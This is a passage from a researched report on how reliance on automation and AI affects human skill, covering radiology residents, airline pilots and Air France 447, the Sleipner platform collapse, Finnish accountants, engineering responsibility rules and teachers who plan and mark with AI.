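Residents also gain more from AI when they use it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, senior residents caught 64.1 percent of cancers with AI, up from 55.4 percent without it. Consultants, who are fully qualified specialists, improved from 68.5 to 70.5 percent, which could be chance. A hospital that withheld AI so that residents could practice unaided might therefore miss cancers that residents would have caught with it, unless a senior colleague caught them.

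AI may also be able to teach, as the small Polish study of new endoscopists suggested. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* contrasts Teng and colleagues' trial with a study that followed students for longer and found that working with AI helped them learn to appraise its output. Appraising an answer is close to what a reviewer does, though it is a different skill from diagnosing a patient unaided.

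The effect probably depends on what the AI requires the trainee to do. Monnerat distinguishes systems that give a diagnosis directly from systems that ask questions and give feedback on the trainee's reasoning. The second kind makes the trainee commit to an answer, as a good supervisor would. It also takes longer, so a department that bought AI to clear a backlog of scans has a reason to choose the first kind.

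## Airline pilots and automated cockpits

Airline pilots have supervised automated systems for decades, far longer than doctors have worked with modern AI. Most learned to fly by hand first, and researchers can use simulators to test them on failures too dangerous to recreate in flight. Aviation therefore offers evidence on how well people keep a skill over a career spent mostly monitoring a machine that does the task.

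### What the automation leaves to the pilot

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates how the pilot should steer and shows this as bars on the main display, which the pilot can follow when the autopilot is off. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg. An alerting system monitors the other systems, identifies faults and recommends remedies for many of them.

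The crew programs the route and then checks the automation's work. For example, when the computer calculates where to begin the descent, the pilots should make their own rough calculation, and when the automation turns the plane onto a new course, they should compare that course with the chart. US officials estimate that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The officials had no industry-wide data to support that figure.

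### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

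According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the aircraft would more or less hold its height without help at this point. The pilot therefore had to make only moderate movements, mainly to keep the wings level in the turbulence. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, the crew were supposed to switch off the flight director and, where necessary, set a safe nose angle and engine power.

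The co-pilot at the controls instead raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued. The left-hand speed display recovered after 29 seconds, before the stall began. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and he raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. The whole sequence took 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

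The BEA listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the factors behind the accident. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, but it followed a known scenario, and neither co-pilot had practised the procedure or manual handling at high altitude. They could not have learned the skill at work either, because airlines use the autopilot at those altitudes to keep aircraft safely apart when they may be separated vertically by only 1,000 feet. The co-pilots' case is therefore closer to never acquiring a skill ("never-skilling") than to losing one ("deskilling").

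Some of the evidence suggests that pilots' skills had faded. An internal Air France safety review had found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had trained from scratch for the airlines, had poor piloting abilities. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 191 hours in the previous three months but had made only seven landings.

But the cockpit's displays and alarms were also misleading. The crew got no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and may have kept them from registering that warning. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back, and then directed the pilot slightly upwards. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data behind the stall warning as invalid and silenced it. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it restored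 the data and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up.

The captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall. Crews in earlier incidents had also dismissed stall warnings as false. The pilot at the controls showed automation bias if he was following the flight director's bars. The whole crew had lost situation awareness. Nobody could test afterwards how well the pilots would have flown with accurate instruments and no surprise. So although the accident is good evidence that a crew can lack a skill when it needs it, it is only weak evidence that years of automation had eroded that skill.

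### Steering and diagnosing

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with various systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew with a second pilot who carried out instructions but never pointed out a problem.

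The 16 pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft. Flying the approach by hand and without the flight director, they stayed within 10 knots of the assigned speed in 45 of 48 cases and within 300 feet of the assigned altitude every time. Only two said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did worse in the busy few minutes when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table gives the higher figure for flying without the flight director, but its text gives it for flying with the flight director.

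The pilots had more trouble when they had to work out where they were. Without the flight management computer, they navigated by radio beacons, as airline pilots once did routinely. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how the equipment worked. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

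Casner and colleagues also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
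| All airspeed displays | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning |

The pilots easily noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to compare the suspect instrument with a working one a few feet away, or followed it while still puzzling over it. With the airspeed fault, which resembled the one on Air France 447, 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, though only five added power. Half resolved the problem after at most two warnings, but the others set off between four and thirteen.

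These results probably reflect deskilling in navigation. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly with radio beacons, and none still practised navigating without the computer's route to refer to. The evidence of deskilling in fault-finding is weaker. Three of the 16 said they had never had much training in it, and those who practised it in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the rest. Casner said in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) that "we're not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting". The study also had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it cannot measure how much skill any pilot had lost.

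### Whether watching counts as practice

A pilot who closely follows the computer's navigation is still thinking about where the aircraft is, which could in principle maintain navigation skills, just as reading AI-written code might maintain a programmer's skills. To test whether pilots follow along, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with the flight management computer running, compared with 5 percent without it.

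Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so differences in mind-wandering could account for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. For the airspeed fault, mind-wandering correlated with the number of stall warnings at 0.76.

This fits the idea that attentive monitoring preserves skill but does not establish it. The researchers measured wandering thoughts and errors on the same day, so a pilot who was tired or easily distracted would have had more of both, however well they had monitored the automation over the years. Casner and colleagues also doubt that people can be taught to keep their minds on a system that seldom fails, which is the vigilance problem Bainbridge described. If they are right, monitoring could preserve skill in principle but fail to do so for most people.

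### How recent practice affects fine control

A larger study seems to contradict the finding that pilots keep their control skills. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without the flight director, and scored how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of performance than total flying hours or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues had already found in 2010 that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to their recent flying, as Gan and Gan note.

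The studies measured performance differently. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed. If a pilot who once stayed within 3 knots now strays by 8, the average deviation would clearly worsen, but Casner and colleagues would count no error. They interpreted Ebbatson's results as this kind of decline, a degree of "rustiness" that produced few serious errors. Their own sample of 16 was also too small to reveal a modest effect of recent practice.

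On this reading, pilots' steering becomes less precise without practice but usually stays within safe limits, while their navigation and fault-finding more often fall outside them. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, found much the same split in pilots who had not flown at all for four months. This split also agrees with Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones.

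A 2010 study for the Flight Safety Foundation, summarised by the DOT Office of Inspector General, rated 30 experienced US airline pilots on manoeuvres flown with only basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 met the official standard, their average scores all fell short, ranging from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, which demand more working out because the pilot has to decide how to enter an oval path and time each leg. Yet 80 percent of these pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Either that practice was not enough, perhaps because they had the flight director on, or they overestimated how much of it they did.

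Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison is also weaker evidence that automation "erodes" these skills than their subtitle suggests. Long-haul pilots make few landings because each flight lasts many hours, so they would get less practice at landing even in an aircraft with no autopilot. The study is strong evidence that fine control depends on recent practice, but it can't separate the practice lost to automation from the practice lost to long flights.

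### Encouraging manual flying without measuring it

After an analysis of flight data identified an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). The alert encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low. Later that year the agency issued a rule requiring more manual manoeuvres in simulator training, including stall recovery and flying with unreliable airspeed. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

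Three years after the alert, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Only two of the nine airlines its auditors visited had analysed their own data on autopilot use. None of the nine specified in its initial simulator programme how much time pilots had to spend flying manually. One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of an error while being graded. A pilot could therefore pass without showing much skill at flying by hand.

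The auditors found a similar gap in monitoring, the pilots' equivalent of reviewing AI output. Only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for the announcements pilots make to each other. The Inspector General asked for measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but refused to base training on such measures.

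The United States has a *minimum practice rule* for airline pilots, meaning a requirement to do a set amount of work by hand, or pass unaided tests, to keep a role. Gan and Gan report that a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. (Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts.) The rule ensures that pilots have some recent practice handling the aircraft. But automation can fly a modern airliner from just after takeoff until landing, so a pilot could comply with very little manual flying in between, and without ever navigating or diagnosing a fault unaided.

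The Air France pilots show the limits of counting landings as a measure of practice. Each had made at least five takeoffs and six landings in the previous three months, though not necessarily all in the same type of aircraft. One of the co-pilots had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualifications current. None of this flying gave them practice in handling the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further than the first alert and encouraged pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, when conditions allowed. It also advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The FAA later drew up a survey asking 324 operators what they had done in response.

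A quota for manual flying practice would be hard to justify with the evidence available. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) used a formula in which skill declines steadily without use to calculate how often pilots should practise. He credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive flying skills fall by about 30 percent in four months, but they tested each pilot on a single day and did not measure change over time. Leonidov, who works for VietJet Air, also notes that current rules don't specifically require manual practice more often than the annual proficiency check.

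Current policy still relies mostly on encouragement. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the agency lists as active, is guidance without legal force. It says every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually and that airlines should identify opportunities to practise on ordinary flights.

The European Union's regulator, EASA, also encourages manual practice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (June 2025), a revision of a 2013 bulletin, but it objects that the American guidance allows for extensive manual flying during normal operations. It recommends that airlines assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board, and that they use flight data to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise. These recommendations are not mandatory either, and EASA concluded that the problem did not warrant a binding safety directive.

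### Why some airlines discourage manual flying

Two of the nine US airlines that the Inspector General's auditors visited discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the exception allowed almost no practice.

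Competition may contribute to policies that discourage manual flying. Automation saves fuel and reduces pilots' workload, and an airline competing on fares has good reason to want both. Manual flying leads to more small deviations now, and it builds a skill that crews may never need in an emergency. But the auditors did not report that either airline was responding to its rivals, and an airline might discourage manual flying because it believes the automation is safer.

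Airspace rules also deprive pilots of practice in manual flying. Some efficient routes require particular automated equipment, and seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of satellite-guided arrivals between 2010 and 2013. These routes let more aircraft use the same airspace, so they would be useful even if airlines didn't compete.

EASA reports that European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Many of these airlines compete for the same passengers. If competition forced them to give up manual practice, their policies should be more alike. Competition may still push airlines to reduce manual practice, but managers evidently have some choice.

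### How far the comparison with AI goes

Aviation became safer as it automated. The FAA, EASA and the Inspector General all credit automation with improving safety, but also warn about pilots' manual skills. An autopilot prevents many errors on ordinary flights, which can outweigh the rare accidents in which a pilot lacks practice. Total harm can therefore fall even if less practice weakens skill, as the third step of the four-step argument claims.

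Leonidov identified 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of a commercial passenger jet. Over about 450 million flight hours, that is one for every six million hours, which gives a rough idea of the remaining risk. Reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, improper control inputs or late recognition of what the aircraft was doing. That category is too broad to show how many resulted from lost skill, since a well-practised pilot can also be surprised or distracted.

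Whether AI will bring a similar net gain depends on how reliable it is in each job and whether people can see its errors. An autopilot sounds a warning when it disconnects, so the crew knows to take over, but a chatbot's wrong diagnosis looks like a right one. The faulty altimeter in the simulator is a closer parallel to the chatbot because the researchers had disabled the alerts. In that test, 12 of 16 experienced pilots strayed from their altitude even though all of them had noticed that something was wrong.

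Most reviewers of AI output have more time than pilots and no need for fine motor control, but they do need the diagnostic skills that the pilots found harder. They may also have far more to check than a flight crew, which supervises one aircraft at a time.

Airlines also have safeguards that most other employers lack, including a second pilot, regular simulator checks, flight recorders and public accident investigations. Despite these, the US regulator could not say in 2016 how often pilots flew by hand. A hospital or software firm that does not record when its staff work without AI is unlikely to know any better how often they do.

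## Structural engineers and accountants who relied on software

An airline crew usually learns within minutes that it has misjudged the automation, but structural engineers and accountants are responsible for calculations whose errors can stay hidden until a wall breaks or a tax office asks a question. Both professions used software for much of this calculation long before generative AI. This section covers one case in which nobody noticed that the software was wrong, and another in which the software was right but problems began when the employer removed it.

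### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, into a fjord to float the deck over it. When the base was about five metres short of the planned depth, one of its walls broke. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million. Two of the paper's four authors had investigated the failure for the firm that designed the base.

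The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, 110 metres high. The small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top, so they filled with water once the cells were submerged. The tricell walls had to withstand the pressure of that water from one side. The designers could not make every wall very thick because the base had to float. They specified the curved outer walls at 490 millimetres instead of 500, which suggests how much they trusted their calculations.

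Those calculations came from *finite element analysis*. An engineer divides a model of the structure into many small blocks. A computer estimates how each block deforms under load while staying joined to its neighbours, then works out the stresses from the deformations. The answer is approximate. According to NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, the calculated forces generally don't balance exactly, and engineers reduce the error by using smaller blocks. A detailed-looking model can therefore be badly wrong at a particular spot.

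At Sleipner the spot was the end of the tricell wall. The wall was held at both ends, so water pushing on its middle produced *shear* near the ends, a force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. According to a report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, the model understated the shear stresses by 47 percent. The designers also overestimated the wall's strength, because their method overstated how much compression helps concrete resist shear. As a result, they left out *stirrups*, steel bars that tie a wall together against shear, at the height where the wall failed.

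Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the contractor's inquiry also blamed the finite element analysis and the weak tricell joints, and that tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed the cause.

### How the error passed review

The design software checked several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations and picked out the critical places, which engineers could check by hand. It did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls, because it understated the force on them and overstated their strength. Collins and colleagues add that "expensive and very formal quality assurance procedures" missed the errors too. Similarly, a programmer who reads only the lines that an automated reviewer selects will not see errors in the lines it leaves out.

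Engineers describe water pressure by its *head*, the height of water that would produce it. Collins and colleagues report heads that show how small the real margin was.

| Water head | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure predicted afterwards by a more advanced computer model |
| 65 m | Estimated head at which the wall failed |
| 70 m | Head the wall had to resist safely |
| About 85 m | Likely strength with stirrups continued higher, or with certain steel bars half a metre longer |
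| 105 m | Strength needed for a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Failure predicted by the building-code formula |

Collins and colleagues conclude that simple hand calculations can always supply most of the important design figures, and that engineers should always do them. The shear in the tricell wall is a good example. At a head of 65 metres, water presses on each square metre with about 65 tonnes of force. If a wall spans four metres (a round figure chosen for illustration), a strip one metre high carries 260 tonnes, and by symmetry each end takes half, or 130 tonnes. A model that understated this by 47 percent would give about 69 tonnes, and an engineer who had done the calculation by hand would see that something was wrong.

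But a hand calculation might not have saved the platform. The code formula put the wall's strength at 120 metres, above the required 105, so an engineer who corrected the load and then trusted the formula could still have approved the wall. To discover the danger, the engineer would also have had to ask why the computer's load figure was so low or whether the formula suited such a wall. The figure of 62 metres, which was very close to the real failure, came from a computer model that Toronto researchers had based on years of experiments with reinforced concrete.

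Engineers can also find weak spots from experience. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the Sleipner error, notes that engineers can often predict where the critical sections will be. An engineer who expected trouble at the tricells would have had a reason to check them regardless of which sections the software selected.

Sleipner is strong evidence that a check can be formally in place and still fail. It doesn't show that the engineers had lost a skill, because nobody tested them. They may have been able to calculate the shear in a wall that the software gave them no reason to examine. The redesign is evidence against a general loss of skill. Correcting the software would have taken too long, with lost gas production worth perhaps $1 million a day, so the designers went back to the slide-rule methods they had used for the first platforms of this type 20 years earlier. By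 the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole replacement by hand and most of it was built. Its deck was installed in April 1993.

So some engineers still knew how to do the work themselves. If they had learned it on the early platforms, they resembled Bainbridge's former manual operators, and a firm staffed entirely by younger engineers might have had to wait for the software. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a 1997 conference paper, called for renewed emphasis on teaching basic structural mechanics.

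### Accountants whose software disappeared

The accounting case comes closer to measuring lost skill. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish company of almost 1,000 people that kept accounts for other businesses. Its accountants had used a specialised program to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Businesses spread the cost of these assets over several years as *depreciation*.

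Depreciation is awkward to handle in Finland because a business can record one amount in its accounts and claim another for tax. If it writes off €10,000 on a machine but claims only €6,000, someone has to keep track of the other €4,000. Small differences build up over the years and become very hard to trace. The software calculated both amounts, accounted for changes in the law and produced a finished tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

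In 2015 the company replaced its old program with a general accounting system to simplify its software, and the accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets. They no longer knew how to do several of them, and there was at least one they didn't know existed. For two years nobody allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation, because the old program had always done it automatically. The company had rejected this function as a "luxury feature" when choosing the new system, without realising what it was. The mistake was discovered when balance sheets didn't match and clients and the tax office began asking questions.

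The researchers discovered this by chance, when some accountants they were interviewing about automation in general complained about the change. The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had worked with both the old program and the new system. One of the three had managed fixed assets by hand before the program arrived and had since lost skill at it. Another had never done the work by hand, so she had never developed the skill (never-skilling).

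For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues returned to the company and brought the total to 25 interviews. The accountants had used the program for more than a decade according to the earlier paper, but for seven years, from 2008 to 2015, according to the later one. The later paper has the more detailed chronology, so seven years is probably the safer figure.

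Neither paper reports test scores from before or after people began relying on the software. The accountants described their own abilities, often years later, and the badly planned change of software would have caused trouble even if they had forgotten nothing. Managers didn't provide features the accountants had asked for, and the colleague with the best training in fixed assets left soon after the change. Still, the two years of missing entries are stronger evidence than the accountants' own sense that their skills had faded.

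The accountants had mostly stopped checking the program's work. They were legally responsible for the tax reports but submitted them without checking them further, and one recalled copying the program's suggested answers straight into replies to the tax office. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. The program seems to have worked almost perfectly, so the case doesn't show how many software errors the accountants would have caught.

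### How the loss fed on itself

The 2023 paper explains this with a model of feedback loops. An accountant can make tedious work easier by doing it attentively until practice makes it quick, or get immediate relief by handing it to a program. Handing it over makes people complacent, so they stop following what the program does, let their knowledge of the rules lapse and no longer examine the results. Their skill then declines, which makes the work seem harder and the program seem more necessary.

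A second feedback loop involved the company's managers. Because the program saved time and produced no visible errors, they had little reason to insist on training. They had appointed one accountant to attend courses and pass the knowledge on. They encouraged the others to attend but didn't require it, and nobody assessed what they knew. One accountant remembered tuning out during internal training because the program would handle any change in the law.

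The program provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that having the explanations available may even have increased reliance on the program, because it reassured people that they could look up the logic if they needed to. An employer that buys an AI system for its explanations should probably check whether its staff read them.

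The loops are an interpretation of one company's history. The researchers showed the model to other accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work. This gives the model some support but does not establish that each link causes the next. The model also allows organisations to escape the loops, because strict professional standards can push them to keep up training even when nothing seems to be going wrong.

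Recovery was slow and relied heavily on what the old program had left behind. The accountants copied its tax form into a spreadsheet and compared their own calculations with its stored results for old clients to work out the rules it had followed. They also studied the law, solved example cases together and wrote manuals. The company made outside training compulsory and hired consultants from the program's maker to repair the worst errors. Recovery would have been harder if the maker had gone out of business. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

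*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial after this experience and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. In the 2018 paper, he had also said that very thin profit margins in outsourced accounting were a reason to keep automating. That sounds like competitive pressure, but it is one manager's view and does not explain why the company first bought the program.

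### What an engineer's signature promises

In many countries, the law requires a licensed engineer to approve certain designs and take personal responsibility for them. American engineers call the standard *responsible charge*. Under the definition quoted in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics ruling from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion", and reviewing only the finished drawings is not enough. North Carolina's rule also calls for the engineer to direct the work as it develops and be able to answer questions about the decisions, according to a summary by the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026).

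This standard is stricter than most human-in-the-loop arrangements. A programmer who approves code that an agent wrote alone would not meet it, even after reading every line. An engineer who really meets it also stays in practice, because setting a design's constraints and arguing over the options exercises much of the knowledge that a reviewer needs.

The NSPE ruling, which the newsletter PE Matters (2025) listed as new in September 2025, applies the standard to AI. An experienced environmental engineer, whose usual reviewer had retired, used AI to draft a report and a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that some dimensions didn't line up and that safety features required by local rules were missing. The society's ethics board held that using the drafting tool was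 not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of its output.

The board treated the engineer as competent, so the case concerns a lapse in care rather than a loss of skill. The parties are unnamed and some of the board's cases are hypothetical, so the case is better read as a ruling on what engineers owe their clients than as a record of an accident.

Other bodies give similar guidance. North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), holds licensees fully responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance" and tells them to keep calculations, drawings and the AI's inputs and outputs. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026), written for the federation Engineers Europe, says that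 engineers cannot delegate approval to a tool and should approve only work they understand. It matches the checks to the risk: tidying up text needs a basic review, while anything that affects safety needs formal verification, a clear trail back to the source data and an independent reviewer.

These rules settle who is to blame, which may make engineers more careful, but they can't by themselves give an engineer the knowledge to spot an error. The independent review that Cortis and colleagues recommend also depends on the reviewer checking places the software did not select, as Sleipner's reviewers needed to.

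*Implementing AI in structural engineering*, from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), warns that firms which give AI the tasks graduates used to do "may be deskilling your younger engineers". This risk is mostly never-skilling, since graduates have yet to learn the work. IStructE suggests keeping such tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves. In separate advice on language models, it tells engineers to ask for one step at a time, such as the formula for a beam's bending resistance with its references, and never for the design of the whole element. An engineer who works this way still has to know which steps a design requires.

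### Errors reported so far

Documented failures caused by AI-assisted structural design are hard to find. Such failures may be rare, or clients and colleagues may catch the errors before construction. Firms also have little reason to publicise them. Reports about ordinary design software are much easier to find, and many reach the public through CROSS, a British scheme in which engineers confidentially report safety problems.

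IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a case in which a faulty computer model led a builder to install less than half the steel reinforcement a concrete slab needed, and the slab cracked. Nobody had checked the model's results with a basic hand calculation, and no independent engineer had reviewed the model. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK* describes a staircase connection in a public building whose calculations assumed that a steel plate would bend in a way it could not. The design team's engineer and the engineer who certified the work both missed the error. The person who reported it blamed overreliance on software and underqualified designers with a weak grasp of first principles. An April 2026 report (CROSS, 2026) concerns wrong data for a steel section in a program's database.

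These cases resemble Sleipner more than the Finnish company. They show people failing to check, but not whether those people could once have found the errors. Reporting is voluntary, so the scheme can't show how often such errors occur or whether they are becoming more common.

There is even less direct evidence about how AI affects engineers' skills. IStructE cites no data for its warning about graduates, and the other guidance also rests on professional judgement. If some firms follow IStructE's proposal to hold back AI tools and others don't, researchers could give both groups of graduates the same flawed designs after a few years, with the software switched off, and compare how many faults each group finds.

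## Teachers who plan and mark with AI

Teachers have to know their pupils to check AI's work, whereas an engineer can check a beam with a formula. A lesson plan must be accurate and suit the class, and a mark must be fair to the pupil. Teachers also have to judge whether pupils understand the material, because a pupil can get the right answer for the wrong reason.

Teachers learn much of what they know about their pupils' misunderstandings from marking and planning, which AI can now do. Suppose a teacher marks a fractions exercise from thirty pupils and notices that nine have added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5, by adding the top numbers and then the bottom ones. She explains how to add fractions again on Monday. If AI marks the exercise and reports an average of 6 out of 10, she knows that the class struggled but not why. Planning also makes her think about last week's mistakes, because she has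 to choose examples that deal with them.

A teacher who hands over this work can therefore lose both practice and up-to-date knowledge of the class. Losing that knowledge reduces situation awareness, which is different from deskilling, and it could happen to an excellent teacher within weeks.

AI can also give teachers information about their students. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 instructors who had built AI tools for their own courses. Four read students' conversations with the tools to find out what the students found confusing. But another instructor said that fewer students now emailed or came to office hours. Chat records also can't fully replace marking, because a student who is confidently wrong may not ask anything.

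### Lessons planned with AI

In a 2024 trial in England, some science teachers used ChatGPT with a guide to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, and others planned without generative AI. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on this work and the other group spent 81.5 minutes, a saving of 31 percent. Experts who rated the lesson resources without knowing which group had made them found no difference in quality.

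NFER, the research body that evaluated the trial, notes that the teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, the free model at the time. Newer models might save more time. NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that teachers typically used the chatbot for one or two activities, such as writing a quiz, and used it less as the trial went on, so they kept most of their practice at planning. The expert panel could judge a worksheet's accuracy and clarity, but it had never met the class and could hardly judge whether the worksheet suited them.

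*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a later trial in Turkey that looked at the effect on pupils. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of teachers an AI assistant, while the others taught as usual. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Teachers who had the assistant mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

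Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average exam results did not change, but pupils of lower-performing teachers did worse and became less confident. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, the education psychologist Kirschner calls the trial "a much needed reality check" on claims that AI will transform education. The trial is also fairly mild evidence of harm, because most pupils learned as much as before.

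Sungu suspects that stronger teachers rewrite the AI's material for their own classes, while weaker ones use it largely unchanged. If so, weaker checking would explain the lower exam results. But the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the AI-generated materials. They also identified weaker teachers by their pupils' earlier marks, so struggling pupils may suffer more from generic material, whoever teaches them. The comparison teachers were free to use other AI tools, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

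Sungu also uses AI in his own university teaching and told FutureEd that its output looks great until he finds that "the numbers don't make sense". Correcting it takes him as much time as the AI saved. The English teachers saved time without any visible loss of quality, but they mostly asked the AI for quizzes and ideas, which are quick to check.

### Marks suggested by AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest of these marking experiments. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of a pupil's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the teacher could correct. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The suggested mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2.

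| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a harsh mark was labelled as coming from AI, the teachers' own marks were still 1.58 points from the fair one on average, a little over half of the original three-point error. The remaining error was 0.20 points larger with the AI label than with the colleague label, or 0.30 points (22 percent) larger after statistical adjustment. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. Teachers corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones under either label, perhaps because they were reluctant to give a pupil 2 out of 10.

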